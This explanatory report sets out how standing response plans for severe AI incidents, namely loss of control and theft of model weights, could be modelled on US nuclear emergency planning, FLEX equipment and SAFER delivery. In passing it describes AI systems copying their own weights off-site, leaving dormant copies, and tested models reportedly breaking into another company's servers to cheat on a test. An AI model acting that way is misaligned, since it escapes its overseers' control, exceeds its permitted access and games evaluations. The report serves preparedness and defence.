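# Prepared and Rehearsed Response Plans for Severe AI Incidents

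## What a standing response plan is and which AI incidents it is for

A standing response plan is a set of arrangements that an organisation keeps ready for an emergency. Fire services, hospitals and nuclear power stations all have such plans, and in the United States a nuclear power station cannot get an operating licence without one. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need a plan for two rare and severe failures. An AI system could operate outside human control, or somebody could steal the weights of a frontier model, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

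A policy on paper is only the start of such a plan. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list what most incident response policies have in common. The list includes definitions, guidelines for ranking incidents, and a statement of which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. An organisation can write all of this down and still be unable to act on the night it matters. A standing plan adds:

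- staff on call, meaning named people and their deputies who have agreed to answer within a stated number of minutes, weekends included;
- tools in place, for example a tested script that cuts a group of servers off from the network, and a way for responders to talk that does not run over the systems under suspicion;
- authority granted, so that the person on duty may shut down a profitable service without first finding the chief executive;
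- agreements signed with cloud providers and outside security firms, which should settle whether the provider may act on its own, for instance by deactivating a service at once;
- practice done, so that the staff know from experience how long each step takes.

Tools, contracts and powers are "pre-positioned" if the organisation has arranged them in advance and can use them within a stated time. To judge a standing plan, an inspector has to test it, for example by ringing the duty phone at night to see who answers, whereas reading a policy is enough to judge it.

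### The stages of a response

NIST's 2012 guide divided the handling of a computer security incident into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the middle of this sequence into more stages for AI. With preparation added at the start, the stages are as follows.

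1. Preparation: the organisation hires, buys, authorises and rehearses.
2. Detection: a person or a monitoring program notices a sign of trouble.
3. Verification: staff establish whether the sign is real and what kind of incident it points to.
4. Containment: responders stop the incident from growing, with its cause still present.
5. Removal of the cause: responders eliminate whatever would start the incident again.
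6. Recovery: the organisation restores what the incident, or the response to it, has damaged or switched off.

The order of the fourth and fifth stages matters more for AI than for most computer faults. Gruetzemacher points out that if responders lift containment before removing the cause, they are back where they started. An AI system that works against its operators might also leave dormant copies of itself on other machines. Responders may therefore have to keep servers or networks switched off after the visible incident ends, and a plan has to allow for the losses this causes.

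NIST replaced the 2012 guide in April 2025. The new version arranges the work under six functions. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. Nelson and colleagues attribute the change to incidents becoming more frequent and taking longer to recover from. In 2012, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and an organisation had usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so organisations should apply lessons as they learn them instead of waiting for a review at the end.

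The guidance gives frontier developers a useful vocabulary and division of roles, but it leaves out the details of how to respond because these change too fast for a fixed publication. It advises organisations to consider written procedures for the most common types of incident, which do not include loss of control or weight theft. Its most relevant advice for those two is to keep procedures for important processes that staff may need urgently in an emergency, such as redeploying the main login system.

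### Loss of control and weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review of AI risks, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and it includes cases in which AI systems slowly accumulate economic and governmental influence. An emergency plan can do little about these slow cases because there is no particular moment at which to call out staff.

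The phrase "extremely costly or impossible" covers two cases that call for different preparation. Gruetzemacher argues that responders need a plan where regaining control is extremely costly, but that where it is impossible, only prevention is useful. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draw a similar distinction based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A standing plan is mainly for bounded loss of control.

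However, the plan has to start on a well-founded suspicion, because nobody can know in the first hour which kind an incident will turn out to be. "Extremely costly" describes the outcome, so responders who waited until an event clearly met the definition would miss the period when it was easiest to stop.

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of the developer's systems. When a system is outside control, the response can aim to end the incident, because the system may still depend on computers that somebody can find and switch off. Stolen weights, however, keep working wherever the thief takes them. Police may seize a server that holds a copy, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists, so nobody can be certain of recalling the weights. The developer's usual controls, such as closing an account, filtering requests or withdrawing the model, work only on machines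 the developer runs. For this reason, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a theft or leak of a powerful model's weights may significantly undermine a government's ability to respond. The best time to act is before the copying finishes, and after that responders have to work on limiting what the holder can do with the model.

The two incidents can also happen together. If an AI system copies its own weights to a computer outside the company, the developer faces both an uncontrolled system and a copy it cannot recover. The team searching for the running system then needs to be in touch with the team tracing the copied weights.

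Three more familiar kinds of trouble need other arrangements:

- In an ordinary outage, a service stops or gives wrong answers. Engineers repair it, and nothing is working to prevent the repair.
- In the misuse of a public model, a person gets dangerous help from a model that is running as its developer intended. Wasil and colleagues treat this as a separate scenario, with the example of users who get round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. If the developer hosts the model, it can cut off the user, and the emergency that remains lies with the police and health authorities.
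- In a routine security breach, an intruder takes passwords or customer records. The company can change a stolen password and make the copy worthless. It cannot do that with weights.

The last of these can be hard to distinguish from weight theft. An intruder seeking model weights may use the same methods as one seeking customer records, and the security team may not know for the first few hours which it is dealing with.

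There is evidence that loss of control is plausible, but it is uneven. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-replication and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That is a grade for the evidence, not a probability, and it is based on systems no newer than mid-2025. OpenAI has since reported that in July 2026, models it was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find material for cheating on the test.

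### Design basis and what lies beyond it

In nuclear engineering, a facility's design basis is the set of events that its built-in safety systems are designed to withstand. A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than any of these.

Suppose, for example, that engineers sized an office building's sprinklers for a fire that starts in a single room. They would put out a burning waste-paper basket, as designed. If a fuel lorry crashes into the lobby and three floors burn at once, the sprinklers still run, but they are not enough. The outcome then depends on whether a fire brigade exists, with a crew on shift and an engine that starts. Better sprinklers would handle larger fires, but some fires would always be too large for them.

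Isolated test environments, access controls, monitoring and training models to refuse harmful requests do for an AI company what sprinklers do for an office building. Standing response plans are for incidents that these safeguards fail to stop or were never designed to handle. The comparison is imperfect because the building's engineers know what size of fire they designed for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND study, found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on how safeguards would interact with them. Without that knowledge, a developer cannot say with much precision where the limits of its safeguards lie. This uncertainty strengthens the case for preparing for incidents beyond those limits, but it also makes the preparation harder to specify.

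### Why rare events get too little preparation

People learn from handling routine incidents. A security team that deals with stolen passwords every week soon learns which alarms are false and which phone numbers are out of date. A company's daily work doesn't correct a plan for an event that has never happened. Such a plan may name a departed employee as its leader for years without anyone noticing.

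The costs of a plan also come before any benefit. Salaries, spare equipment and days lost to exercises count against this year's budget, and the plan may never be needed. If an incident has a one per cent chance of happening in any year, a manager who stays in post for five years has a 95 per cent chance (0.99⁵) of leaving before it occurs, so a manager who cancels the plan will usually look prudent. Competition adds to the pressure to cut such spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trade-off that AI companies may face between releasing products faster and investing in reducing risk.

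Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that the same incident would do $10 billion of damage, $1 billion of it to the developer, and that a plan costing $20 million a year would halve the damage. If the incident has a one per cent chance of happening each year, the plan would save the developer an expected $5 million a year, which is less than it costs. The expected saving for everyone, including the developer, would be $50 million a year, two and a half times the cost.

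A sceptic can fairly object that this result depends on the assumed yearly chance of an incident. If that chance is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the same calculation puts the saving to everyone at $5 million, and the plan is no longer worth its cost to anyone. No one has a reliable figure for the chance. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators neither to dismiss loss of control nor to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence behind them. An up-to-date duty roster and a tested way to disconnect servers are easier to justify than a dedicated emergency team, because they cost little and are also useful in ordinary breaches, whereas the team can be justified only by the rare event.

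### The time test

A plan can stop an incident only if the responders finish before the incident becomes irreversible:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to irreversibility

Detection time here is measured from the start of the incident, not from the alarm, and includes verification. Suppose an AI agent begins copying itself to rented computers outside the company at two in the morning, and after six hours the copies will have spread to machines that nobody can list. The figures below are invented, but any developer would have to go through the same steps.

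| Step | Written policy only | Standing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and verify | 4 h (day staff read the alert at six) | 40 min (an engineer on call reads it) |
| Decide | 2 h (staff look for someone with authority) | 15 min (the duty officer has it already) |
| Act | 1 h 30 min (engineers work out how to cut access) | 35 min (they run a tested script) |
| Total | 7 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min |

The company acts an hour and a half too late if it has only a policy, but has four and a half hours to spare if it has the plan, even though its responders are equally capable in both cases.

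Weight theft can leave less time to respond. A one-terabyte file (eight trillion bits) takes about two hours and thirteen minutes to copy over a connection that carries one billion bits a second. The standing plan in the table would interrupt that transfer with some forty minutes left. Over a connection ten times faster, the copy is complete in just over thirteen minutes, before the engineer on call has verified the alert. Only a limit set in advance would help in that case, such as an automatic cap on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights.

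The time available to respond, on the right of the inequality, is the hard quantity to estimate. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, so that time runs out before the response begins. Gruetzemacher expects that some incidents could move faster than people can decide. For cases where control is lost through a fault or because systems interact too quickly, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers that act at a preset trigger, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Where a system is working against its operators, he prefers deliberate steps that a person authorises one by one, so the response time again includes the time people take to decide. A developer can shorten that decision time by agreeing in advance who may take each step and on what evidence.

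## How nuclear licensing requires emergency plans

Before a US nuclear reactor may run, its operator must settle who makes decisions in an emergency, on what evidence and how fast. The requirement is in the Code of Federal Regulations at 10 CFR 50.47, *Emergency plans*. It bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, from issuing an initial operating licence unless the agency finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency.

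Whether people can carry out an emergency plan and whether they will are separate tests. Sirens, trained staff and passable roads show that they can. A power company can pay for sirens, but it cannot ensure that everyone will carry out the plan, because many of the people involved do not work for it. For example, it cannot order a county's police to direct traffic.

The NRC reviews the operator's plan for the site, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews state and local governments' plans for the surrounding area. The NRC then makes a single finding that covers both. In a licensing proceeding, FEMA's view stands unless someone rebuts it with evidence.

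An applicant that fails to meet a standard may still get a licence if it persuades the NRC that the gap is not significant for that plant, that it is promptly taking steps to compensate for the gap in the meantime, or that there are other compelling reasons to let the plant run. The NRC needs to be satisfied only with the operator's on-site preparedness before it allows the operator to load fuel and test the plant at up to 5 per cent of rated power.

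### Three Mile Island and the 1980 rule

The NRC introduced this condition after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, operators misread what was happening, and about half the core of one reactor melted. Two days later, with officials still unsure of the plant's state, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. More than 100,000 people left, far more than he had advised to, although little radioactive material had escaped.

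The NRC concluded in its final rule, *Emergency Planning* (1980), that careful siting and engineered safety features were not enough without the ability to protect people during an accident. It also learned from the confusion in Pennsylvania that events inside a plant affect how state and local authorities react, even if the public receives no significant dose of radiation. The rule required operators to submit state and local emergency plans along with their own.

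Emergency planning makes people more likely to limit the consequences of an accident, as the NRC explained when it amended the rules in the Federal Register (2011). Planning does not prevent the initial failure, and the NRC does not normally include its benefit when calculating accident probability. The requirement therefore does not depend on a precise estimate of how likely a meltdown is. Probability still affects how much planning the NRC requires, because a 1970s task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based the system on a full range of accidents and their likelihood. The task force had detailed studies of reactor accidents, but AI developers have nothing comparable.

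### The sixteen planning standards

Section 50.47 sets sixteen standards for emergency plans. They fall into six groups.

- **Responsibility and staffing (standards 1, 2, 3 and 16).** The plan assigns duties to the operator and to each state and local organisation. Every shift has enough people to begin the response, and each main organisation can reinforce its staff around the clock. The operator has arranged how to ask for outside help, and trained planners keep the plan up to date.
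- **Classification (4).** The operator uses a standard set of emergency classes based on plant instruments and measured releases. State and local plans rely on the operator's information for their minimum first steps.
- **Notification and public information (5, 6 and 7).** Planners decide the content of the first and follow-up messages in advance. Residents receive regular information about how they would hear of an emergency and what to do first.
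- **Facilities and measurement (8 and 9).** The operator maintains emergency facilities and equipment, and has methods for estimating what an accident is doing beyond the fence. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.155, covers equipment stored for accidents beyond the design basis.
- **Protective actions and their aftermath (10 to 13).** Planners consider evacuation, sheltering indoors and potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. They estimate how long an evacuation would take and update the estimate. They also set exposure guidelines for emergency workers, arrange medical care for contaminated casualties and prepare general plans for recovery and return.
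- **Exercises and training (14 and 15).** The organisations hold periodic exercises and smaller drills, correct the deficiencies that these reveal, and train everyone who may have to help.

FEMA's regulations contain the same standards for state and local plans, so both agencies judge plans against one list. The standards leave much unspecified. For example, they call for "adequate" staffing and "prompt" communications without giving a number of people or minutes.

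*Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations contains much of the detail. An applicant must discuss its preliminary emergency plans when it applies to build a plant, years before it applies to operate it. The 1980 rule expanded the appendix to require two response centres. Engineers in a technical support centre on the site advise the control room without crowding into it. Managers in an emergency operations facility nearby direct the company's wider response, and state and local staff can join them there. The appendix also requires back-up communications, specialised training and a data link that sends plant readings to the NRC. Operators must switch on the link within an hour of declaring any emergency above the lowest class.

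### Four emergency classes

Appendix E sets four classes of emergency, in order of increasing severity: an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency. A plant enters a class when it reaches an "emergency action level", a reading or observation that the operator has agreed with the NRC beforehand. Operators develop these levels from an industry document, *Methodology for Development of Emergency Action Levels*, which the NRC lists as endorsed guidance in its *Regulations, Guidance, and Generic Communications*.

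| Class | Trigger: electrical power | Trigger: radioactive release |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | No power from the grid for 15 minutes | Twice the plant's permitted rate for an hour |
| Alert | Only one source of power left for 15 minutes | A dose of 0.01 rem beyond the site boundary |
| Site area emergency | No mains-type (alternating-current) power from any source for 15 minutes | A dose of 0.1 rem beyond the site boundary |
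| General emergency | No such power, and operators either do not expect it back within a stated number of hours or cannot cool the core adequately | A dose of 1 rem beyond the site boundary |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources combined.

Under the triggers for electrical power, an operator can declare even the highest class, a general emergency, before any radioactive material has escaped. According to the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025), a general emergency means that the core is melting or badly damaged, or is about to be, and that the containment building may fail. It also covers an attack in which the operator has lost physical control of the plant. Because the operator sets the trigger readings in advance, the shift manager does not have to debate during an incident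 whether conditions are bad enough to declare an emergency.

### Planning zones and time limits

A large reactor has two planning zones around it. The inner zone has a radius of about ten miles and covers the area where people might breathe in or be exposed to a radioactive plume. The outer zone has a radius of about fifty miles and concerns food and water. Officials there may test supplies and take unsafe ones off the market, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* by NEI, the industry's trade body. Planners adjust the exact boundaries to population, terrain, roads and county lines. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, the NRC rejected a petition to enlarge the zones, concluding that their basis was still sound for existing reactors.

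Inside the inner zone, the response has to meet a series of short time limits. The 2011 amendments require an operator to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within fifteen minutes of the relevant readings becoming available. It must then be able to notify state and local authorities within fifteen minutes of the declaration. Under current guidance, the operator sends its recommendation for protecting the public along with that notification. The 1980 rule set a design objective of completing the first public warning within fifteen minutes of the authorities hearing from the operator.

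The operator recommends protective measures, but a public official, usually the governor or the incident commander, decides whether to order them. When the emergency is over, the operator ends the declaration, and state and local authorities decide when people may go home.

An invented accident shows how the parts fit together.

1. At 01:00 a storm brings down the power lines to a plant. Two diesel generators start, and the reactor shuts down safely but still needs cooling. At 01:15 the shift manager declares an unusual event.
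2. At 02:10 one generator fails. Fifteen minutes later only one source of power remains, so the shift manager declares an alert. Engineers travel in to staff the technical support centre, and the data link to the NRC goes live.
3. At 03:30 the second generator fails. At 03:45 the plant is in a site area emergency and running its essential instruments on batteries. State and county officials are now at their posts.
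4. At 05:20 the instruments indicate that the core is no longer getting enough cooling. The emergency director declares a general emergency at 05:30, ten minutes into the fifteen allowed.
5. At 05:40 the company notifies the state and the counties. It recommends that people within two miles of the plant, and those up to five miles downwind, should leave.
6. At 05:52 the governor accepts the recommendation. County staff sound the sirens and broadcast a prepared message, and by 06:05 most people in the zone have heard the warning.

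The public is alerted 45 minutes after the critical reading. By then, the earlier declarations have given officials more than four hours to prepare, which is a large part of the declarations' value.

In a fast accident, a release could begin before residents were warned, even if everyone met their time limits. The fifteen-minute limit on notifying the authorities goes back to a 1975 reactor safety study, which assumed that a release could begin as little as thirty minutes after an accident started. If the operator took the full fifteen minutes to declare an emergency and another fifteen to notify the authorities, and the warning system then took its full fifteen, residents would be warned after 45 minutes. One commenter told the NRC that officials have a further fifteen minutes to decide what measures to take, which would bring the total to an hour. These limits are maximums, however, and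 the NRC now believes that more than thirty minutes would be available before a release.

### The duty to hold exercises

Appendix E requires each site to exercise its emergency plan every two years. The NRC (2005) set out in a later rule that the exercise must test whether the procedures have adequate timing and content, whether emergency equipment, communications and public warning systems work, and whether staff know their duties. The NRC (1996) had changed the interval from one year to two after Virginia Electric Power Company petitioned for the change in 1992.

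State and local authorities take part in the exercises held every two years. A new plant must also complete a joint exercise with them within the two years before it receives its first full-power licence. NRC inspectors evaluate the operator's performance, and FEMA evaluates the off-site response. If an exercise does not give the NRC reasonable assurance, the operator must hold another.

An exercise is a poor test if participants know what will happen. In 2006 the commissioners told their staff to develop scenarios that would challenge participants without conditioning them to expect a particular sequence of events. The 2011 amendments then required each plant to vary its scenarios over an eight-year cycle. One scenario must involve an armed attack. Another must start at one of the two highest emergency classes or escalate to it rapidly, and another must involve little or no radioactive release,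 so that staff also practise not ordering an evacuation.

### Shoreham and the problem of refusal

While the 1980 rule was still a draft, power companies saw that if a licence depended on state and local emergency plans, a county could block a reactor by declining to write one. The NRC acknowledged that some plants might be affected, but compared this with the power states already had over reactors through zoning and other laws. It noted that the two differed because a decision about a site is generally made once, whereas emergency planning needs state and local governments to renew their commitment periodically. The commissioners expected state and local officials to act as partners.

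The Long Island Lighting Company had nearly finished a reactor at Shoreham, on Long Island, when Suffolk County's legislature concluded in February 1983 that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident. Traffic from much of the island would have had to leave westwards, through or past New York City. The county refused to take part in planning, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported it. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and carry out other public duties. A New York court ruled in 1985 that the company had no legal power to perform those duties.

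The NRC allowed the plant to run at up to 5 per cent of its power in 1985, because a low-power licence did not depend on the plans for the surrounding area. In 1987 it changed section 50.47 to deal with refusal. Under what became known as the "realism rule", an operator may submit its own plan in place of the missing government one if it can show that:

- the state's or county's refusal is wholly or largely the reason it cannot comply;
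- it has made a sustained, good-faith effort to win their participation, and has given them copies of its plan;
- its plan, with measures to make up for the gaps, gives reasonable assurance that operating the plant does not endanger public health and safety.

When the NRC judges such a plan, it assumes that officials would do their best to protect the public in a real emergency. It may also presume that they would generally follow the operator's plan. An opponent can rebut that presumption, for example by producing in good time a workable government plan that officials would use instead.

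It is reasonable to assume that officials will act in an emergency, since even a sheriff who opposed a reactor in court would probably not ignore a meltdown. But this assumption is mainly about officials' willingness to act, and much less about their ability. Police who have never rehearsed an evacuation may willingly follow the company's plan but carry it out badly. The NRC therefore has to assess the expected response case by case, along with anything the operator has done to compensate for weaknesses in that response.

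The change came too late for Shoreham. In February 1989 the company agreed to give up the plant so that the state could have it dismantled. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April, but the reactor, which had cost more than $5 billion, never went into commercial operation. Large cost overruns and cracked parts in the emergency generators also contributed to the project's failure, but the refusal held up the full-power licence for years while interest on the debt accumulated. Any licensing rule that depends on an independent body's help gives that body leverage over the applicant. A cloud provider or government agency would have the same leverage if an AI developer's plan relied on it.

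### Plants that already have a licence

The NRC cannot withhold a licence it has already issued, so the 1980 rule added a condition for operating plants. If deficiencies mean the NRC can no longer make a favourable finding, the operator has four months to correct them. If it does not, the commissioners must promptly decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other enforcement action. They can order an immediate shutdown at any time if public health or safety requires it.

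The NRC had considered a stricter version with automatic shutdown. Commenters objected that this would punish companies and their customers for failures by state or local officials, and the agency kept its discretion. It can weigh whether a deficiency matters at that plant, and whether a strong part of one plan makes up for a weak part of another. An operator that misses the deadline therefore knows that the NRC will have to make a decision, but not what it will be.

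Under Section 50.47, the NRC can renew an operating licence without a new finding on emergency planning. The agency reasons that renewal concerns the ageing of the plant, whereas emergency planning is overseen continuously through the standards and the required exercises. This makes the exercises especially important, because a plant may run for decades after the only time its owner had to prove its emergency plan to get a licence, and roads and populations change in that time. In 2026 the NRC proposed to lengthen renewals from twenty years to forty.

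### Whether evacuation does more harm than good

Moving people is itself dangerous, particularly for hospital patients and care home residents. In June 2020 Thomas McKenna petitioned the NRC to ensure that protective actions in a general emergency would probably do more good than harm. He argued that the rules were based on analyses, some over forty years old, that overstated the likely releases and ignored the health effects of displacement.

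He estimated that displacement set off by the declaration of a general emergency might kill 12 times as many members of the public as radiation would, and 15 times as many elderly care home residents. Where officials moved people because of projected doses, he estimated that displacement might cause between 24 and 600 times as many deaths among the public as it prevented.

The NRC accepted part of this in July 2025 and agreed to consider all four issues in the petition in its rulemaking. It distinguished evacuation from prolonged displacement. Its studies had found that evacuations, both planned and improvised, saved lives, but a study it published in 2021 found that prolonged displacement leads to additional deaths among vulnerable people and to other illness in the wider population. The agency agreed that such displacement may cause more deaths than radiation, but said the number was difficult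 to estimate precisely and did not endorse McKenna's ratios. It also rejected his claim that its current guidance would cause excessive evacuation.

The disagreement is about how severe a release planners should expect. In more recent NRC studies, modelled accidents developed more slowly and released less radioactive material than earlier work had suggested. The studies projected essentially no immediate deaths from radiation and a very small increase in the long-term risk of fatal cancer. If those results are right, evacuating a ten-mile zone as a precaution would prevent few deaths, and the displacement may well cause more deaths than it prevents. Opponents of the petition pointed to Chernobyl and Fukushima, questioned the models' assumptions and argued for planning around the worst case. They also feared that the change would weaken protection and reduce the industry's obligations to the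 people it displaces.

The EPA's guidance on radiation emergencies includes the principle that an action should do more good than harm. The NRC's regulations do not state this principle, but the agency said it would consider adding it. A reactor's emergency plan has to account for two possible mistakes, leaving people in danger and moving them unnecessarily. An operator could face a similar choice when deciding whether to switch off an AI service that hospitals depend on.

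### The performance-based alternative and the 2026 proposal

Small reactors and new designs made the fixed ten-mile zone harder to justify. The NRC therefore created an alternative set of rules, 10 CFR 50.160, in *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), published in the Federal Register. These rules are open to reactors with a thermal output below 1,000 megawatts, designs that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, and certain facilities that do not generate power. Large water-cooled reactors, the kind in commercial use across the United States, stayed under the older rules because they already had a working system and their owners had shown no clear interest in changing it.

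Under the new "performance-based" route, an operator must demonstrate that it can carry out the main emergency functions, but has more freedom in how it carries them out. According to an NRC letter describing the rule, these functions include classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, recommending protective actions and limiting the accident. The plan must still identify the operator's contacts and arrangements with government agencies, and explain how the public will receive information.

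The planning zone is the area where a member of the public could receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours and where people would need prompt protective measures decided in advance. The dose calculation accounts for how likely the accident is, what it would release, how fast it would develop and the weather. For a small reactor, the zone may end at the site fence. The NRC then makes no finding on state and local radiological plans and relies on ordinary local emergency services to work with the operator.

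On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to let reactors of every type use section 50.160. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is part of a revision that followed a May 2025 presidential order to overhaul the NRC's regulations. If a power reactor stays under the older standards but its zone ends at the site boundary, or it has no zone, the NRC would decide case by case how much of certain parts of Appendix E applies. The proposal would also add definitions of design basis and beyond-design-basis events to the NRC's main reactor rules.

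The NRC says the change would match planning more closely to risk. It argues that officials should reserve prompt, precautionary evacuation for the most severe events, and that responders could still act beyond a smaller zone, which limits only the measures decided in advance. The counter-argument is that improvised measures take longer, so a county that has no sirens and has held no joint exercise would start further behind if the calculation turned out to be wrong. The change would also affect the balance of power between operators and counties seen at Shoreham. If an operator's zone ended at its own fence, the operator would not need a finding on the county's plan, and the county could no longer delay a licence by refusing to write one.

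The proposal has not become law. The NRC published it in the Federal Register on 16 July, and the comment period closed on 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) in Nuclear News. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the NRC's programme, listed the final rule for 29 December 2026, but by 1 September its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed it for 26 February 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, large water-cooled reactors remain under the sixteen standards and Appendix E, with a planning zone of about ten miles.

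## Emergency equipment stored in advance and shared between nuclear plants

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan, and the reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi power station shut down automatically. A tsunami more than 14 metres high then flooded the site. Together, the earthquake and tsunami disabled most of the station's electricity supply, from both the grid and its own equipment. Reactors still produce heat after they shut down, and without power the operators could not keep the fuel cool, so three reactors melted down.

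The planning standards that American plants already had to meet would have helped officials warn and move residents, but would not have supplied a working pump to a site where the pumps had lost power. In July 2011, an NRC task force concluded that American plants posed no imminent danger but recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis (NRC, 2019). On 12 March 2012, the agency ordered every operator to prepare to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool and protect the containment building for an indefinite period without the plant's permanently installed sources of alternating current. It made requirements for events beyond the design basis permanent in 2019.

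### Planning for lost power, whatever the cause

Three months before the order, the industry had proposed a way of doing this, called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". The NRC's *Flexible Mitigation Strategies for Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016), a guide to what the agency accepts, traces the method to earlier arrangements for handling the loss of a large area of a plant to fire or explosions.

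FLEX planners start from the damage rather than its cause, because nobody could be sure that a set of procedures covered every event that might disable a reactor. They assume that the whole site has lost alternating current, that the emergency generators have failed with no prospect of a quick repair, and that the plant has lost normal access to the sea, river or lake that carries away its heat. They then prepare to restore cooling and protect the containment. The same portable pump is useful whether a flood, a tornado or something nobody foresaw caused the failure. An AI developer could plan in this way for the loss of its monitoring system or of control over a group of servers, without first predicting how it would happen.

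Planners may assume that battery power is still available, so the assumed damage is less severe than the worst case. Some commenters told the NRC that a plan also had to assume the loss of battery power to fully address what happened at Fukushima. The agency kept the milder assumption for calculating how long staff have to act, and added fallback measures for worse damage. Staff would operate by hand the pumps that do not need alternating current, such as those driven by steam, and take instrument readings with portable meters.

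The cause of an accident still matters when an operator decides where to store the equipment, because a flood that disables the emergency generators may also disable the portable ones. Each site therefore works out whether it faces floods, high winds, extreme cold or extreme heat, and every site has to consider earthquakes.

The response has three phases.

1. **Installed equipment.** Staff use whatever still works in the plant, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps.
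2. **Portable equipment on the site.** They bring generators, pumps and hoses out of storage and connect them.
3. **Equipment from outside.** Further generators and pumps arrive to back up the first set and keep the plant cool until permanent systems work again.

Engineers at each plant calculate how long each phase can last. For example, if the batteries would last eight hours and a crew needs five to bring out and connect a generator, the plant has three hours to spare. Operators checked these margins by timing control-room actions in simulators and walking staff through the outdoor work. The time test for an AI incident uses the same kind of calculation, but at a nuclear plant engineers can estimate the time available from the physics of heat and water.

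Some newer reactors do not need the second phase, because natural processes cool them for long enough without portable equipment. Partly for this reason, the NRC left the three phases out of its permanent rule and kept them in guidance. One commenter wanted the phases named in the rule, to give inspectors something definite to check. The NRC answered that a rule based on results would allow better designs.

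### Delivering equipment within 24 hours

The outside equipment comes from two national centres, in Memphis and the Phoenix area, run by the Strategic Alliance for FLEX Emergency Response (SAFER). *National SAFER Response Centers* (Mundy and Brush, 2014), a white paper signed on SAFER's behalf, describes the organisation. Either centre can supply any nuclear plant in the country, and the industry chose cities far enough apart that no single event should disable both centres.

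SAFER commits to delivering the first item within 24 hours of a plant's request. A duty officer takes the call at any hour and starts an automated call-out. Within an hour, staff reach the control centre in Lynchburg, Virginia, and staff at the equipment centres respond. The control centre has a back-up in Birmingham, Alabama. The logistics coordinator then decides whether to send the equipment by road or air, based mainly on distance.

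| Use of the 24 hours for a delivery by road | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff respond to the call-out | up to 1 h |
| Lorries drive 720 miles at 45 miles an hour | 16 h |
| Staff choose a centre, check the roads, load and unload, and absorb delays | about 7 h |

SAFER uses cargo aircraft for part of the journey to any plant more than about 720 miles from the centre. The plan depends heavily on the assumed driving speed. If damaged roads cut the average to 35 miles an hour, a 720-mile drive would take more than 20 hours and leave less than three and a half hours of the day for everything else. At 30 miles an hour, the drive would take the whole day. The centre's staff therefore review road conditions with the haulier, FedEx Custom Critical, before they commit to a route.

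The 24-hour promise covers only the delivery of the first item to a holding area on the site. Workers still have to move it into position and connect it, and the rest of the shipment may come later. A plant must therefore be able to rely on its own equipment for more than a day.

Each site has a staging area roughly 25 to 35 miles away, so that lorries don't have to drive straight into a disaster area. At that distance ordinary telephones and radios should still work, and a helicopter can carry a load to the plant without running out of fuel. SAFER's technicians can unload and prepare the equipment there. Lorries then take it to a holding area inside the site, and workers move it from there to where the plant will use it. If lorries can reach the site directly, they skip the staging area.

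If roads are blocked, helicopters carry the equipment. SAFER designed each item to weigh no more than about 8,000 pounds (3,600 kilograms) so that a Sikorsky S-61 or similar helicopter can lift it. An S-61 can carry about 10,000 pounds, but over a shorter distance. SAFER has contracts with several helicopter companies because any one company's aircraft may be at work elsewhere in North America. It also prepares in advance the flight plans that aviation authorities must approve for carrying loads over populated areas. While SAFER calls the companies, the plant asks its state for helicopters and asks the NRC to seek federal ones.

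Each centre holds enough standard equipment for four reactor units, plus one spare of each active item, such as a pump or generator, so that maintenance doesn't leave it short of equipment. Planners chose four after dividing the country into regions and asking how many reactors one hurricane, flood, earthquake or tornado could affect. A larger event would require both centres to send equipment and would leave the country without a reserve.

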